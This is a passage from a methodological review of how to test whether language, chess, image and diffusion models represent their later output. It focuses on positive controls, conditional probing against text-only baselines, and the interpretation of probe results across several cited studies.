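Rofin and colleagues add a third way, which they call circuit sharing, that a model can come to represent a feature it does not need to predict the next token. The model uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at position 30, training for that position can make the feature appear at position 10 too. Myopic training does not prevent this, because it blocks only the gradients that pass through earlier hidden states.

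To separate the three influences, they trained a model, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order. At each step, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its final form. One model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of previous moves. Probes could recover the state of the board, including squares that made no difference to the next legal moves. For those squares, the 95% confidence intervals for the three influences were:

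| Part of the gradient | Influence on squares not needed for the next move |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Pre-caching contributed to these representations, but circuit sharing seems to have contributed more. A feature that doesn't help predict the next token is therefore weak evidence that the model is preparing for later tokens.

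This method requires retraining, which is too expensive for large models. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead scored the features of a sparse autoencoder by their effect on the finished model. They took texts that strongly activated a feature, removed the feature at its most active token, and measured how much the prediction changed at each of the following positions. If $d_1$ is the change in the prediction of the next token and $d_2, d_3, \ldots$ are the changes further on, the score is

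$$Q = \frac{d_2 + d_3 + \cdots}{d_1}$$

A high $Q$ means that the feature matters mainly for later tokens, as expected from pre-caching. The text is the same with and without the feature, so different words in between cannot cause a later change. This avoids the problem with patching the counting model.

Scores for the 14,565 features with a noticeable effect ranged from 0.002 (a feature related to HTML and CSS code) to 13,710.8 (a feature related to class and method definitions). Features for code and formal structure were common at both extremes.

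Rofin and colleagues then trained linear look-ahead maps, each of which predicts a token up to five places further ahead from one hidden state. They measured how closely each feature's direction matched the main directions the map uses. This match correlated negatively with $Q$ at all distances, so features that mattered mainly for the next token tended to match better. If look-ahead came mostly from pre-caching, features with a high $Q$ should have matched best. The researchers call the negative correlation strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

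It does support the narrower conclusion that, on ordinary text, a linear probe for tokens a few places ahead tends to rely on features the model needs immediately. The probe's success is therefore poor evidence of pre-caching. There are several reasons not to conclude that the model doesn't prepare for later tokens.

Because $Q$ is a ratio, a feature can score highly while having little effect on later tokens. Suppose that removing feature A changes the next prediction by 1.0 and the later ones by 0.5 in total, while removing feature B changes them by 0.01 and 0.1. B has a $Q$ of 10 and A has a $Q$ of 0.5, although A affects the later tokens five times as much. Planning can also lower $Q$. Backward planning requires a representation of *accountant* to influence the choice of "an" before it, so removing that representation just before "an" would change the immediate prediction, which lowers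 $Q$.

The look-ahead map also has to work on all kinds of text, so it favours information that helps often. It may therefore miss the total of a list of numbers, which helps only if a question about the total follows. A correlation over thousands of features could also hide a few that do represent later words. Finally, as Rofin and colleagues point out, $Q$ describes the finished model and can't show what produced a feature earlier in training.

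### Tasks that require looking ahead

If a method finds no preparation, either the model does not prepare or the method is too weak to detect it. A positive control, which is a task that a model cannot solve without looking ahead, helps to decide between these. If the method finds no preparation on that task, its negative results on other tasks are not good evidence that the model does not prepare. The sine task was a positive control for myopic training, and it showed that the gap becomes large when pre-caching is necessary.

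Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared a task that requires looking ahead with one that mostly doesn't. They trained small GPT-style models on each:

- **Grammar text:** sequences of 16 to 67 symbols from an artificial grammar, in which nearby symbols largely determine what can come next.
- **Path finding:** a list of connections between numbered nodes, in random order, after which the model has to write a route from node 1 to node 2. In the short version, two routes from node 1 reach the goal and two others of the same length do not. Each correct route has two nodes between start and goal, or four in the long version.

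They measured mutual information instead of training probes. A compression network assigned all the hidden states of a prompt, except those of the last layer, to one of 256 codes. Another assigned the last-layer hidden state at each later token to one of 64 codes. Both networks learned only to reconstruct the hidden states, without any labels. The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed

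$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $A$ is the code for the prompt and $B$ is the code for the later token.

On grammar text, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On path finding, it stayed comparatively high. In the short version of that task, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node after the start than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

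A positive control works only if the model solves the task. In the short version, a model that chose one of the four routes at random and then followed it perfectly would succeed half the time. The model trained on next-token prediction succeeded 92% of the time, so it must have looked ahead. The long version has two correct routes and one dead end, so choosing at random would succeed up to two thirds of the time. The same kind of model reached only 60%, so its accuracy does not show that it looked ahead at the first step. A model trained to predict two tokens at once reached 85%, which is better evidence of looking ahead.

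Mutual information does not solve the counting problem either, because the current number determines all later ones, so it would stay at its maximum at any distance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues accept that the measure is not a direct test of planning and use it only for comparisons within one setting.

Their comparison of routes has a better control. When the model wrote one correct route, they measured how much information the prompt's code contained about the other correct route and about a dead end. The prompt lists the connections of both the unused route and the dead end, which share no intermediate nodes. In the model trained on next-token prediction, the code contained 7.60 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the dead end in the short version, and 1.45 times as much in the long one. A route's presence in the prompt does not explain this difference.

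### The case against probes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that probes are unreliable for measuring how far ahead a model plans. On grammar text, their probes clearly beat chance only when predicting the next token. When the probes predicted later hidden states instead of tokens, the error was similar at every distance.

Part of the argument is that a probe's error depends on how much its target varies. Suppose $X$ is a random whole number from 1 to 10. One target is always 0, and another equals $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that sees $X$ makes no errors on the constant target, although $X$ contains no information about it. The probe makes many errors on the other target, about which $X$ contains 1.66 bits. Another part is that multiplying a target by a constant can make one probe-based measure of information arbitrarily large.

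These are good reasons not to compare raw scores across horizons, but comparing each score with a baseline solves the problem in both examples. A baseline that always guesses 0 is also perfect on the constant target, so the probe does no better than the baseline. Rescaling a target does not change $R^2$, which already compares the probe with always predicting the average.

They also object that a powerful probe can learn a relationship that the model never computes. That is why probes need matched controls, but mutual information has the same weakness. The test on grammar text doesn't show whether the probes were too weak, because there was little long-range information to find. The short path-finding task would have been a better test.

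### Chess puzzles and the random-network baseline

Probes can succeed when a task requires looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board like tokens. It receives one position and outputs a probability for every legal move. The researchers switched off the search program that normally explores later positions.

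To find positions that require looking ahead, they started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a weaker version did not. They then trained a probe to predict where the player's piece would land on the third move, after the opponent's reply. The probe received the hidden states and the target square of the first move. With hidden states from after the twelfth layer, it was right 92% of the time, while the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela was right 15% of the time.

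The random copy receives the same board, so this baseline shows that the probe did not solve the puzzles by itself. It is less informative about the trained network, because the third move often exploits a threatened piece or weak square, and a network that only recognised these might also let a probe score far above 15%. The weaker version of Leela would be a harder control, since it presumably recognises many threats but fails these puzzles. The 92% applies to positions that Leela solves and that have one clearly best line, so it is weak evidence about ordinary positions.

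The causal tests make simple pattern recognition a less likely explanation. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then copied the hidden state of one square at a time from the altered board into the original run. In the tenth layer, copying the state of the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered them by only 0.55. They also found an attention head that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's. Removing this link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

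Leela cannot be pre-caching here, because each board is a separate input and no later run reads the hidden states from this one. Leela represents the third move because it helps to choose the first, just as *accountant* helps to choose "an". A model can therefore look ahead without pre-caching, and a by-product of the current prediction may still be look-ahead.

Later work on the same engine suggests that one score cannot summarise the network's look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that it varies greatly between positions, extends up to seven moves ahead and covers alternative lines of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead, so a wrong move does not prove that the look-ahead left out the right one.

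For a probe on a language model, the positive control should use the same model, a similar horizon and the same number of training examples as the main test. Short path-finding problems would work if the model solves them well above the rate for guessing the first step, though rhyming couplets are more natural. The researcher trains the probe to predict the second node from the model's activations before it has written any of the route. The control predictor gets the nodes directly connected to the goal, since one of these must come just before the end. If the probe cannot beat this control on problems that the model solves, its failure on ordinary text is weak evidence about whether the model looks ahead.

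## Comparing the probe with predictors that see only the text

The controls so far use only parts of the text, such as the last token, the position or a rough summary of the topic. A more demanding control uses the whole prefix. Its score depends on how much computation it can perform, and the researcher has to limit that computation because an unlimited control would match every probe.

### Why no probe can beat an unlimited control

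A hidden state $h$ holds no information about the later output $y$ that the prefix $x$ lacks, so it adds nothing for a control that makes full use of the prefix:

$$I(h;y \mid x) = 0$$

A copy of the model would be one text-only control. It reads the prompt, writes the answer and checks it for the property the probe has to predict. If the model's output is greedy, the copy is always right. If the output is sampled, the copy can write many answers and count how often each outcome occurs, which brings it as close to the noise ceiling as the researcher likes. No probe can do better, even if the model prepares its entire answer before writing the first word.

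The solution is to compare predictors of limited power. Suppose each prompt asks whether the sum of two random whole numbers is even, and the probe has to predict the model's answer. Knowing whether one number is odd doesn't help without knowing whether the other is. A linear classifier on word counts adds up a separate contribution from each number, so it minimizes cross-entropy by giving each answer a probability of one half. But if the model has computed the answer by the end of the prompt, a linear probe may be able to read it from a single direction in the hidden state. The prompt already contained all the information, and the model has converted it into a form that a linear predictor can use. A small neural network trained on the text would match the probe if it could combine the two numbers.

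### Conditional gain

Hewitt and colleagues give this idea a formula in *Conditional probing* (2021). It rests on $\mathcal{V}$-information, which is the information that predictors from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. The family might be all linear classifiers, for example. If $b$ is the input of the control predictor, the uncertainty that remains about the target is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

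$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid b) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(y \mid b)\right]$$

The conditional gain is the further reduction when the predictor also receives the hidden state:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to y \mid b) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid b) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid b, h)$$

To estimate it, a researcher trains one predictor on $b$ joined with $h$ and another on $b$ joined with zeros, then takes the difference between their held-out cross-entropies. The zeros keep the two predictors the same size.

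A more common method, which *Conditional probing* calls baselined probing, trains one predictor on $h$ alone and another on $b$ alone, then compares them. This comparison can miss information that $h$ adds to $b$ when the two predictors succeed on different examples. Suppose the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and the control and the probe each leave 0.70 bits, but a predictor with both inputs leaves 0.45 bits. The difference between the separate predictors is zero, while the conditional gain is 0.25 bits. In principle, the conditional gain is never smaller than the difference, because a predictor with both inputs can ignore $b$.

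It can't be negative in principle either, because the combined predictor can also ignore $h$. A negative estimate usually means that the combined predictor has overfitted, which happens easily when someone adds thousands of hidden-state dimensions to a handful of other features.

Researchers often subtract accuracies or AUROCs instead of cross-entropies, and these scores have a maximum. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states add to a baseline that uses information from the output. On a task whose labels depend on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596. Yet hidden states alone did better on the identifier task than on the multiple-choice questions. The gains on the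 identifier task were small because the baseline was already close to the maximum, since the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826 for Qwen. Even a very good probe could add little. Gains on different tasks are therefore hard to compare unless the baseline's score is reported too.

### Four kinds of text reader

A text reader is a control predictor whose only input is text. The simplest one represents a text by its word counts, with weights that favour distinctive words. The usual weighting is TF-IDF, which in its basic form gives word $w$ in text $d$ the weight

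$$\mathrm{tf}(w,d)\,\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $\mathrm{df}(w)$ is the number of texts that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero. A linear classifier then predicts the target from the weights.

More powerful readers can rule out more explanations:

| Text reader | What it can use | What a conditional gain over it shows |
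|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with a linear classifier | Words and short phrases | The choice of words, as a linear classifier can use it, does not fully explain the probe's score |
| Sentence embedding with a linear classifier | The general meaning of the passage, as another model summarises it | A general summary does not fully explain it |
| Small language model fine-tuned on the target | Word order and relations between distant words | A reader of this size, trained on this much data, misses some of the information |
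| Another large model with the same prompt | Knowledge of the world and some reasoning | The information is hard to infer from the prompt even for a capable model |

Jung and colleagues used the second kind of control predictor for story events. The order of the table is only approximate, because a large model that has seen no labelled examples may do worse than word counts if the target depends on the tested model's habits, such as the topics on which it tends to fail. The researcher should therefore give the large model some labelled examples or train a classifier on its hidden states.

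The formula does not determine which reader to use. *Conditional probing* advises choosing the family of predictors for reasons outside the theory, so the researcher has to name the reader and justify choosing it.

### Matching the reader to the probe

Like any matched control, a text-only predictor needs the same data splits and tuning effort as the probe, and its text has to end at the token from which the probe's hidden state is taken. In each fold, the researcher has to refit every step that learns from data, using only the training data. For a TF-IDF predictor, this includes the vocabulary and the document counts. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* follows this rule for its probe. It uses only the training data to fit the scaling and compression of the hidden states, and the regressions that remove prompt length from each of 2,560 dimensions.

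Combining the inputs can also go wrong, as Jan Kirin found in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Kirin compressed the probe's input, 24,576 numbers per answer, with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Earlier versions compressed the hidden states together with a few surface features, such as the answer's length. In one dataset, those features kept only 0.011% of the weight after compression. The combined probe was then almost the same as the probe on hidden states alone, so the reported gain was really the difference between two separate predictors. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the other features afterwards.

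### A probe and a word counter with the same score

Kirin compared the probe with three predictors that see only the text. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It answered synthetic logic questions, in which it had to decide from a list of facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe had to predict from the early reasoning whether the final answer would be correct.

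In an earlier test, the probe received everything the model had written before its final-answer line. But when Kirin checked 1,557 answers, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting one. In the new test, the probe received only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin left out answers that a detector flagged as stating a conclusion within those tokens. Kirin chose 48 tokens without looking at the labels, because it was the longest cutoff at which at least 75% of training answers had not yet stated a conclusion.

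The text readers received the same prompt and 48 tokens. One used TF-IDF. The others were fine-tuned language models: DeBERTa-v3-large, which is designed to read text rather than write it, and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kirin tested them on two sets of questions. The second set contained only problems with longer proofs, and its labels came from the first final answer in each response instead of the last. The table gives the AUROC:

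| Predictor | First set, across questions | Second set, across questions | Second set, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| TF-IDF | 0.641 | – | 0.75 |
| DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.616 |

On the first set, the probe beat TF-IDF by 0.118 (confidence interval 0.032 to 0.206), so word choice did not fully explain its score. DeBERTa did as well as the probe. If Kirin had used only Qwen, the hidden states would have seemed to contain much more information than the text.

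Fine-tuned readers can also be unstable. When Kirin relabelled the first set using the first final answer, only 77 of 1,745 labels changed, but DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 while the probe's rose to 0.777. Much of this may be due to chance, because the original test data contained only 45 incorrect answers and each reader was trained only once. A researcher should train several readers, each more than once, before concluding that the text is not enough.

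The second set shows why the conditional gain is worth computing. A baseline with token probabilities and six facts about the question, such as the proof's depth, scored 0.681 across questions, and the probe alone scored 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline. The confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, but whether it included zero depended on how the software divided the training questions into folds. Across 31 random variations of that division, the gain stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but the interval excluded zero in only 16.

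The comparison with word counts was less favourable to the probe. When both the probe and the TF-IDF reader were given information about difficulty, the probe's advantage across questions was 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050. The interval includes zero but is also consistent with a modest advantage.

When comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, and the TF-IDF predictor did so in 75%. Across all 237 pairs, with each answer scored by a predictor that had not been trained on its question, the rates were 71% for the probe and 76% for the TF-IDF predictor.

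Kirin found a likely explanation: in 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. The conclusion nearly always came after the 48 tokens, so the early text must contain some sign that the model is about to finish quickly. If word counts can pick up that sign, the probe's score is no evidence that the model separately represents whether its answer will be right.

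This explanation came after the results, and the first set was less clear. In that set, the probe beat DeBERTa within questions by 0.096 (interval 0.029 to 0.163) when Kirin scored all the answers, but the difference on the 57 held-out pairs was unresolved.

### Refusals, wrong answers and the wording of the question

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared two targets for the same probe: whether the model would answer correctly, and whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. Kazei uses "confabulation" to mean a confident wrong answer. The main model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 784 factual questions and then graded 235 of its answers as correct, 147 as refusals and 402 as wrong.

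Each question was about a well-known fact, an obscure fact, or an event after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Without the questions about obscure facts, nearly all the difficult ones would have been about recent events. A probe could then have predicted errors by detecting a recent year in the question.

The probe received the hidden state of the last prompt token. Kazei compared it with four baselines on the same folds:

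- TF-IDF on the question.
- Simple features of the question, such as its length, any year it mentions and the number of capitalised words.
- The same features with the subject area, for example history or cinema.
- The same features with the subject area and the category.

The table gives accuracies in per cent and uses the best of the four baselines for each row:

| Target and questions | Always guessing the most common label | Best baseline | Probe | Difference |
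|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all 784 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, 296 before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, 153 obscure | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong, 549 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong, 393 after the cutoff | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

On the largest sets, the probe beats guessing the most common label by 12.4 points for correctness and 16.2 for refusals, but it beats the best baseline by only 2.4 and 7.4. The differences from the best baseline are no larger than the variation between folds for correctness, but about four times as large for refusals. Part of each difference comes from selection, because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but only the best of four baselines. These figures also compare separate predictors, and the hidden states might add more to a predictor that uses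 both them and the text.

Whether Qwen's hidden states appear to reveal much more about a coming refusal than about correctness depends on the baseline and the grader. For correctness over all questions, the best baseline includes the category, which indicates how hard the question was meant to be. In a rerun, the probe led TF-IDF alone by 6.0 points for correctness and 7.7 for refusals. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, with access to web search, regraded the answers, the lead over TF-IDF rose to 9.8 points for correctness and fell to 3.9 for refusals.

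The probe's lead over the best baseline also varies between models. For refusals, it was 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which refused nearly every question about recent events that it could not answer. For correctness, Kazei also tested PopQA and TriviaQA, two other sets of factual questions, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The leads were 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B, but 24.9 and 21.3 for Llama. Llama refused many of these questions, and a refusal counted as incorrect, but the leads were still 20.8 and 17.7 points with refusals left out. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since the lead on PopQA was only 5.8 points for the larger Qwen3-4B.

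Even Llama's large lead is only over simple text-only predictors. Questions about famous people are usually easier than questions about obscure ones, but a TF-IDF predictor has no way to identify a famous person whose name is missing from its training questions. Another language model could, and it might close part of the gap.

For refusals, Qwen's own probabilities for its first word are a more direct control than any predictor that sees only the text. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with "As", and the ten tokens that score highest along the probe's direction are all versions of that word. The probe was also most accurate with the final hidden state, from which Qwen computes those probabilities. It may therefore be predicting little more than the next token. A researcher could test this by measuring how much the hidden state improves on predictions made from the probabilities alone.

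### Asking a second model to describe the activations

Instead of training a probe, some researchers use verbalisation, which means inserting a hidden state into a second language model and asking that model what the state contains. Comparison with a text-only predictor is more important here because the second model has extensive knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisation reveals anything that the second model could not infer from the original text.

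One of the two methods tested, Patchscopes, inserts the hidden state of one token into a prompt, much as *Future Lens* did. It needs no further training when the same model produces the hidden state and reads the prompt. The other, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), inserts the hidden states of all tokens from one layer into a model trained to answer questions about them. The tasks asked for facts about something in the text, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. In the control, the same kind of model received the text and the question without any activations.

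Average accuracy over six categories was as follows:

| Method | Input besides the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Hidden states of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Hidden state of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only control | Original text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the control, which saw only the text, matched or beat both LIT and Patchscopes. LIT did better in some categories. With Llama, for example, it identified athletes' sports with an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the control. But the scoring favored both methods over the control. An answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and LIT had been trained to answer briefly. Patchscopes had one attempt for each layer of the second model and was scored correct if any of them was right.

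Li and colleagues then tested whether the hidden states contain enough of the text to explain LIT's answers. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from hidden states. An ordinary Llama model given only the reconstructed text averaged 0.64 on the same six categories, as did LIT. LIT could therefore be recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

In a stricter test, the researchers taught the first model biographies of invented people, including facts such as country and favourite food that the second model could not have known. Both methods scored zero on every attribute. The researchers then did the reverse, teaching only the second model about invented people and inserting hidden states from a first model that knew nothing about them. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45. With at most ten options per attribute, some of these answers could be lucky guesses,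 but the rest must have come from the second model.

A linear probe has no general knowledge, so this last problem does not affect it in the same way. But verbalisation could mislead anyone who uses it to find out what a model is about to write. Suppose the second model receives the hidden state at the end of a story's opening and describes a plausible ending. The second model may have recovered the opening from the hidden state and continued the story itself. The control is to give the second model the opening as text and ask for the ending.

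### When the reader does as well as the probe

If a predictor that sees only the text does as well as the probe, the model may still have the representation. A copy of the model would match every probe from the text alone, whatever the model represents. Rhymes are a more realistic example. Someone with a rhyming dictionary could often guess that a line ending in "fright" will lead to one ending in "night". But Ma and Rui changed the coming rhyme in Gemma-3-27B by patching the hidden state at the line break, so Gemma uses information stored there even when the rhyme is easy to guess from the text. A model may well prepare its most predictable words the most thoroughly.

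The model may still represent its later output, as the reply argues, but the probe's score is not evidence that it does. If a predictor without access to the model scores as high, we would expect the probe's score with or without such a representation. A tie with TF-IDF is the most damaging, because counting words involves no understanding of the passage. A tie with DeBERTa is less damaging, because DeBERTa has many layers and needs training for the task, whereas the probe is linear. The tested model has therefore probably computed some of what DeBERTa had to learn, but we still can't tell whether this concerns the later output or only the current passage.

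A probe that ties with the reader may still have a conditional gain above zero, because the two may succeed on different examples. The researcher should therefore train the combined predictor as well. A small gain is easier to interpret if the researcher decides beforehand how large it must be to matter. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, the confidence intervals for all four gains were above zero, but only one, for Llama on the multiple-choice questions, was entirely above the study's stricter threshold of 0.02.

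Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which two models respond differently, which can make the comparison more informative. To apply this to later output, a researcher could give both models the same prompts and train two probes to predict what model A will write, one on A's hidden states and one on B's. The probe on B then serves as a strong text-only predictor, and the two probes can have the same design if the models are of similar size. If A's hidden states predict A's output better, the advantage probably comes from something specific to A, although A may simply be better at representing this kind of text. Predicting B's output as well helps to separate these explanations, because if A merely represents the text better, its hidden states should also predict B's output better than B's own do.

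## Images and layouts: a plan, or the continuation of what is already there

When a model generates an image, the prefix includes the unfinished picture as well as the prompt, and that picture often reveals much of what is missing. If the top half shows a horse's head and back, a probe that predicts legs below is no evidence that the model has planned them.

Most image generators are either autoregressive or diffusion models. An autoregressive model generates a picture one token at a time, usually row by row from the top left. Each token is a code from a fixed vocabulary and stands for one patch in a grid; a separate network maps patches to codes. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it from the whole picture at each step, so "later output" means the picture after more steps, not a part further down the canvas.

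### Distance on the grid and distance in tokens

Neighbouring patches tend to resemble each other, but neighbours on the grid can be far apart in the sequence. If the grid is 24 patches wide, the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ (counting from zero) is token number $24r + c$, so the patch directly below it comes 24 tokens later. Consecutive tokens can also be at opposite edges of the picture, when one row ends and the next begins. A probe's accuracy could therefore rise again at 24 and 48 tokens ahead without any planning, because those targets lie directly below the current patch.

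It is better to report accuracy by the target's distance from the nearest patch already drawn than by its distance from the current patch or the number of tokens ahead, because the model has access to everything it has drawn so far. Suppose it has just drawn row 10, column 5. A target 12 tokens ahead, in row 10, column 17, is 12 columns from the current patch, but the patch directly above the target has already been drawn. The same is true of every target up to 24 tokens ahead, except in the top row. A target five rows from the nearest drawn patch is about 120 tokens ahead.

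*Mirai* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the grid matters in training. It trains LlamaGen-B, an autoregressive image model, with an extra objective that pulls its hidden states towards features of three target patches. FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), was 6.36 without the extra objective, 6.20 when the targets were the next three patches in token order, and 5.22 when they were the nearest three on the grid. Grid targets also did better than token-order targets when there were four or nine of them, although with nine the grid result was slightly worse than with no extra objective. The experiment suggests that token order is a poor measure of which patches belong together, but it does not show what an ordinary model's hidden states contain.

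*Understand Before You Generate* (2025) found that autoregressive image models rely mainly on nearby patches and on the condition they receive, such as a class label. Linear probes did very badly at the first steps, and their accuracy fell again after step 192. These results give little support to the idea that the models start with a plan for the whole picture, though a linear probe could have missed one.

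### What a half-denoised picture contains

In a diffusion model, the whole layout can be present long before the picture looks finished. In flow matching, a common form of diffusion, the noisy picture is a mixture of the clean picture $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Generation starts at $t = 1$, which is pure noise, and ends at $t = 0$. At each step, the network predicts the difference $v = \epsilon - x_0$. Subtracting $t$ times this prediction from the noisy picture gives an estimate of the finished one:

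$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v$$

The estimate is called the preview. It starts blurry and sharpens as the noise disappears. The network has to estimate the whole clean picture at every step, so a rough representation of the final layout is part of its current task. In an ordinary diffusion model, each step passes only the partly denoised picture to the next, so the network cannot store hidden states for later, as a language model can when it pre-caches. An early layout in its activations may still influence the final picture, but only by affecting how the network changes the picture at that step.

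In *Video Models Reason Early* (2026), video models generated clips of an agent moving through a maze. For the vast majority of random starts, the preview settled on a rough route within the first few steps, and the route visible at step 5 matched the final one. The model computes all the frames together, so the end of the clip is computed no later than the beginning. A probe that predicted the agent's route from activations after step 5 might be detecting only what anyone could see in the preview.

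The preview does not always reveal what the probe is meant to predict. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for changing the style of images, found that early previews were highly ambiguous and only later ones showed a stable structure. The preview is therefore a more demanding control for some models and steps than for others, so the researcher has to run it at every step where the probe is tested.

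### Four controls for pictures

Each of the following controls predicts the probe's target from something other than the model's hidden states:

| Control | What it can explain |
|---|---|
| Copy the nearest visible patch, or the last frame of a video | Colours, textures and objects that simply continue |
| Predict the average picture | Objects near the centre, sky at the top |
| Train the same probe on the raw input | Layout that is already in the noisy picture or the patch codes |
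| Run an ordinary detector on the unfinished picture and on the preview | Layout that is already visible |

Copying what is already there works like the persistence forecast for topics. The control should learn from training pictures how often two patches match at each distance from each other. For video, it should also continue any movement. If a ball moves four pixels per frame, copying the last frame gives an error of 40 pixels after ten frames, while assuming a constant speed gives no error until the ball bounces or slows down.

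The same problem arises with robots. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), sparse-autoencoder features indicated what a robot was about to do, such as close its gripper or lower its arm. On OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, these features kept their meaning on new runs. None of the baselines (individual neurons, random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained copy of the model) yielded a feature that kept its meaning. But the baselines did not include predicting that the arm will keep moving as it is moving now, which is probably right most of the time.

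The average picture matters because photographers usually place the main subject near the centre. Studies often score a predicted outline with the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted area $A$ with the true area $B$:

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Suppose a predictor ignores the picture and always marks a square 256 pixels wide in the middle. If the object is a square of the same size but 64 pixels further to the right, each square overlaps three quarters of the other, and the Dice coefficient is 0.75.

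For a diffusion model, the raw input is the noisy image the network receives at that step, but the starting noise is worth testing too. In *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models* (2024), Ban and Wang found patches of the starting noise that tend to produce objects. Moving such a patch into another noise image made an object appear in the chosen area. They also trained a detector to find these patches from the noise alone. A probe that predicts an object's position at the second step may therefore be detecting a pattern that was already in the starting noise.

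If the sampler adds no further noise, the prompt and the starting noise determine the finished picture, so the researcher has to limit the computation of a control that receives both, as with a text reader.

### Stable Diffusion in 2023

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) ran an influential early test on Stable Diffusion v1, a latent diffusion model, in *Beyond Surface Statistics*. The model removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. A separate network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), then turns the finished latent into an image.

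Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images from different prompts, using 15 steps for each. They labeled the finished images with two existing models. TRACER marked the most prominent object, and MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel. After removing unsuitable images, such as corrupted ones and ones in which TRACER found no object, they had 246 for training and 371 for testing. They trained linear probes to predict the labels from the self-attention layers at each step.

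The probes improved quickly during the first five steps and little after that. In the study's examples, the probe's output showed a recognisable main object at step 2 and the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while the decoded pictures still looked like noise. TRACER did not detect the object in those noisy pictures, and MiDaS failed on the hotel room until step 11.

The researchers also trained probes on the VAE's own self-attention layer and on a randomly initialised copy of the diffusion network. The depth error in the table is the root mean squared error, so lower is better:

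| Probe | Step | Object (Dice) | Depth (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Diffusion model | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| VAE | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Random copy, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

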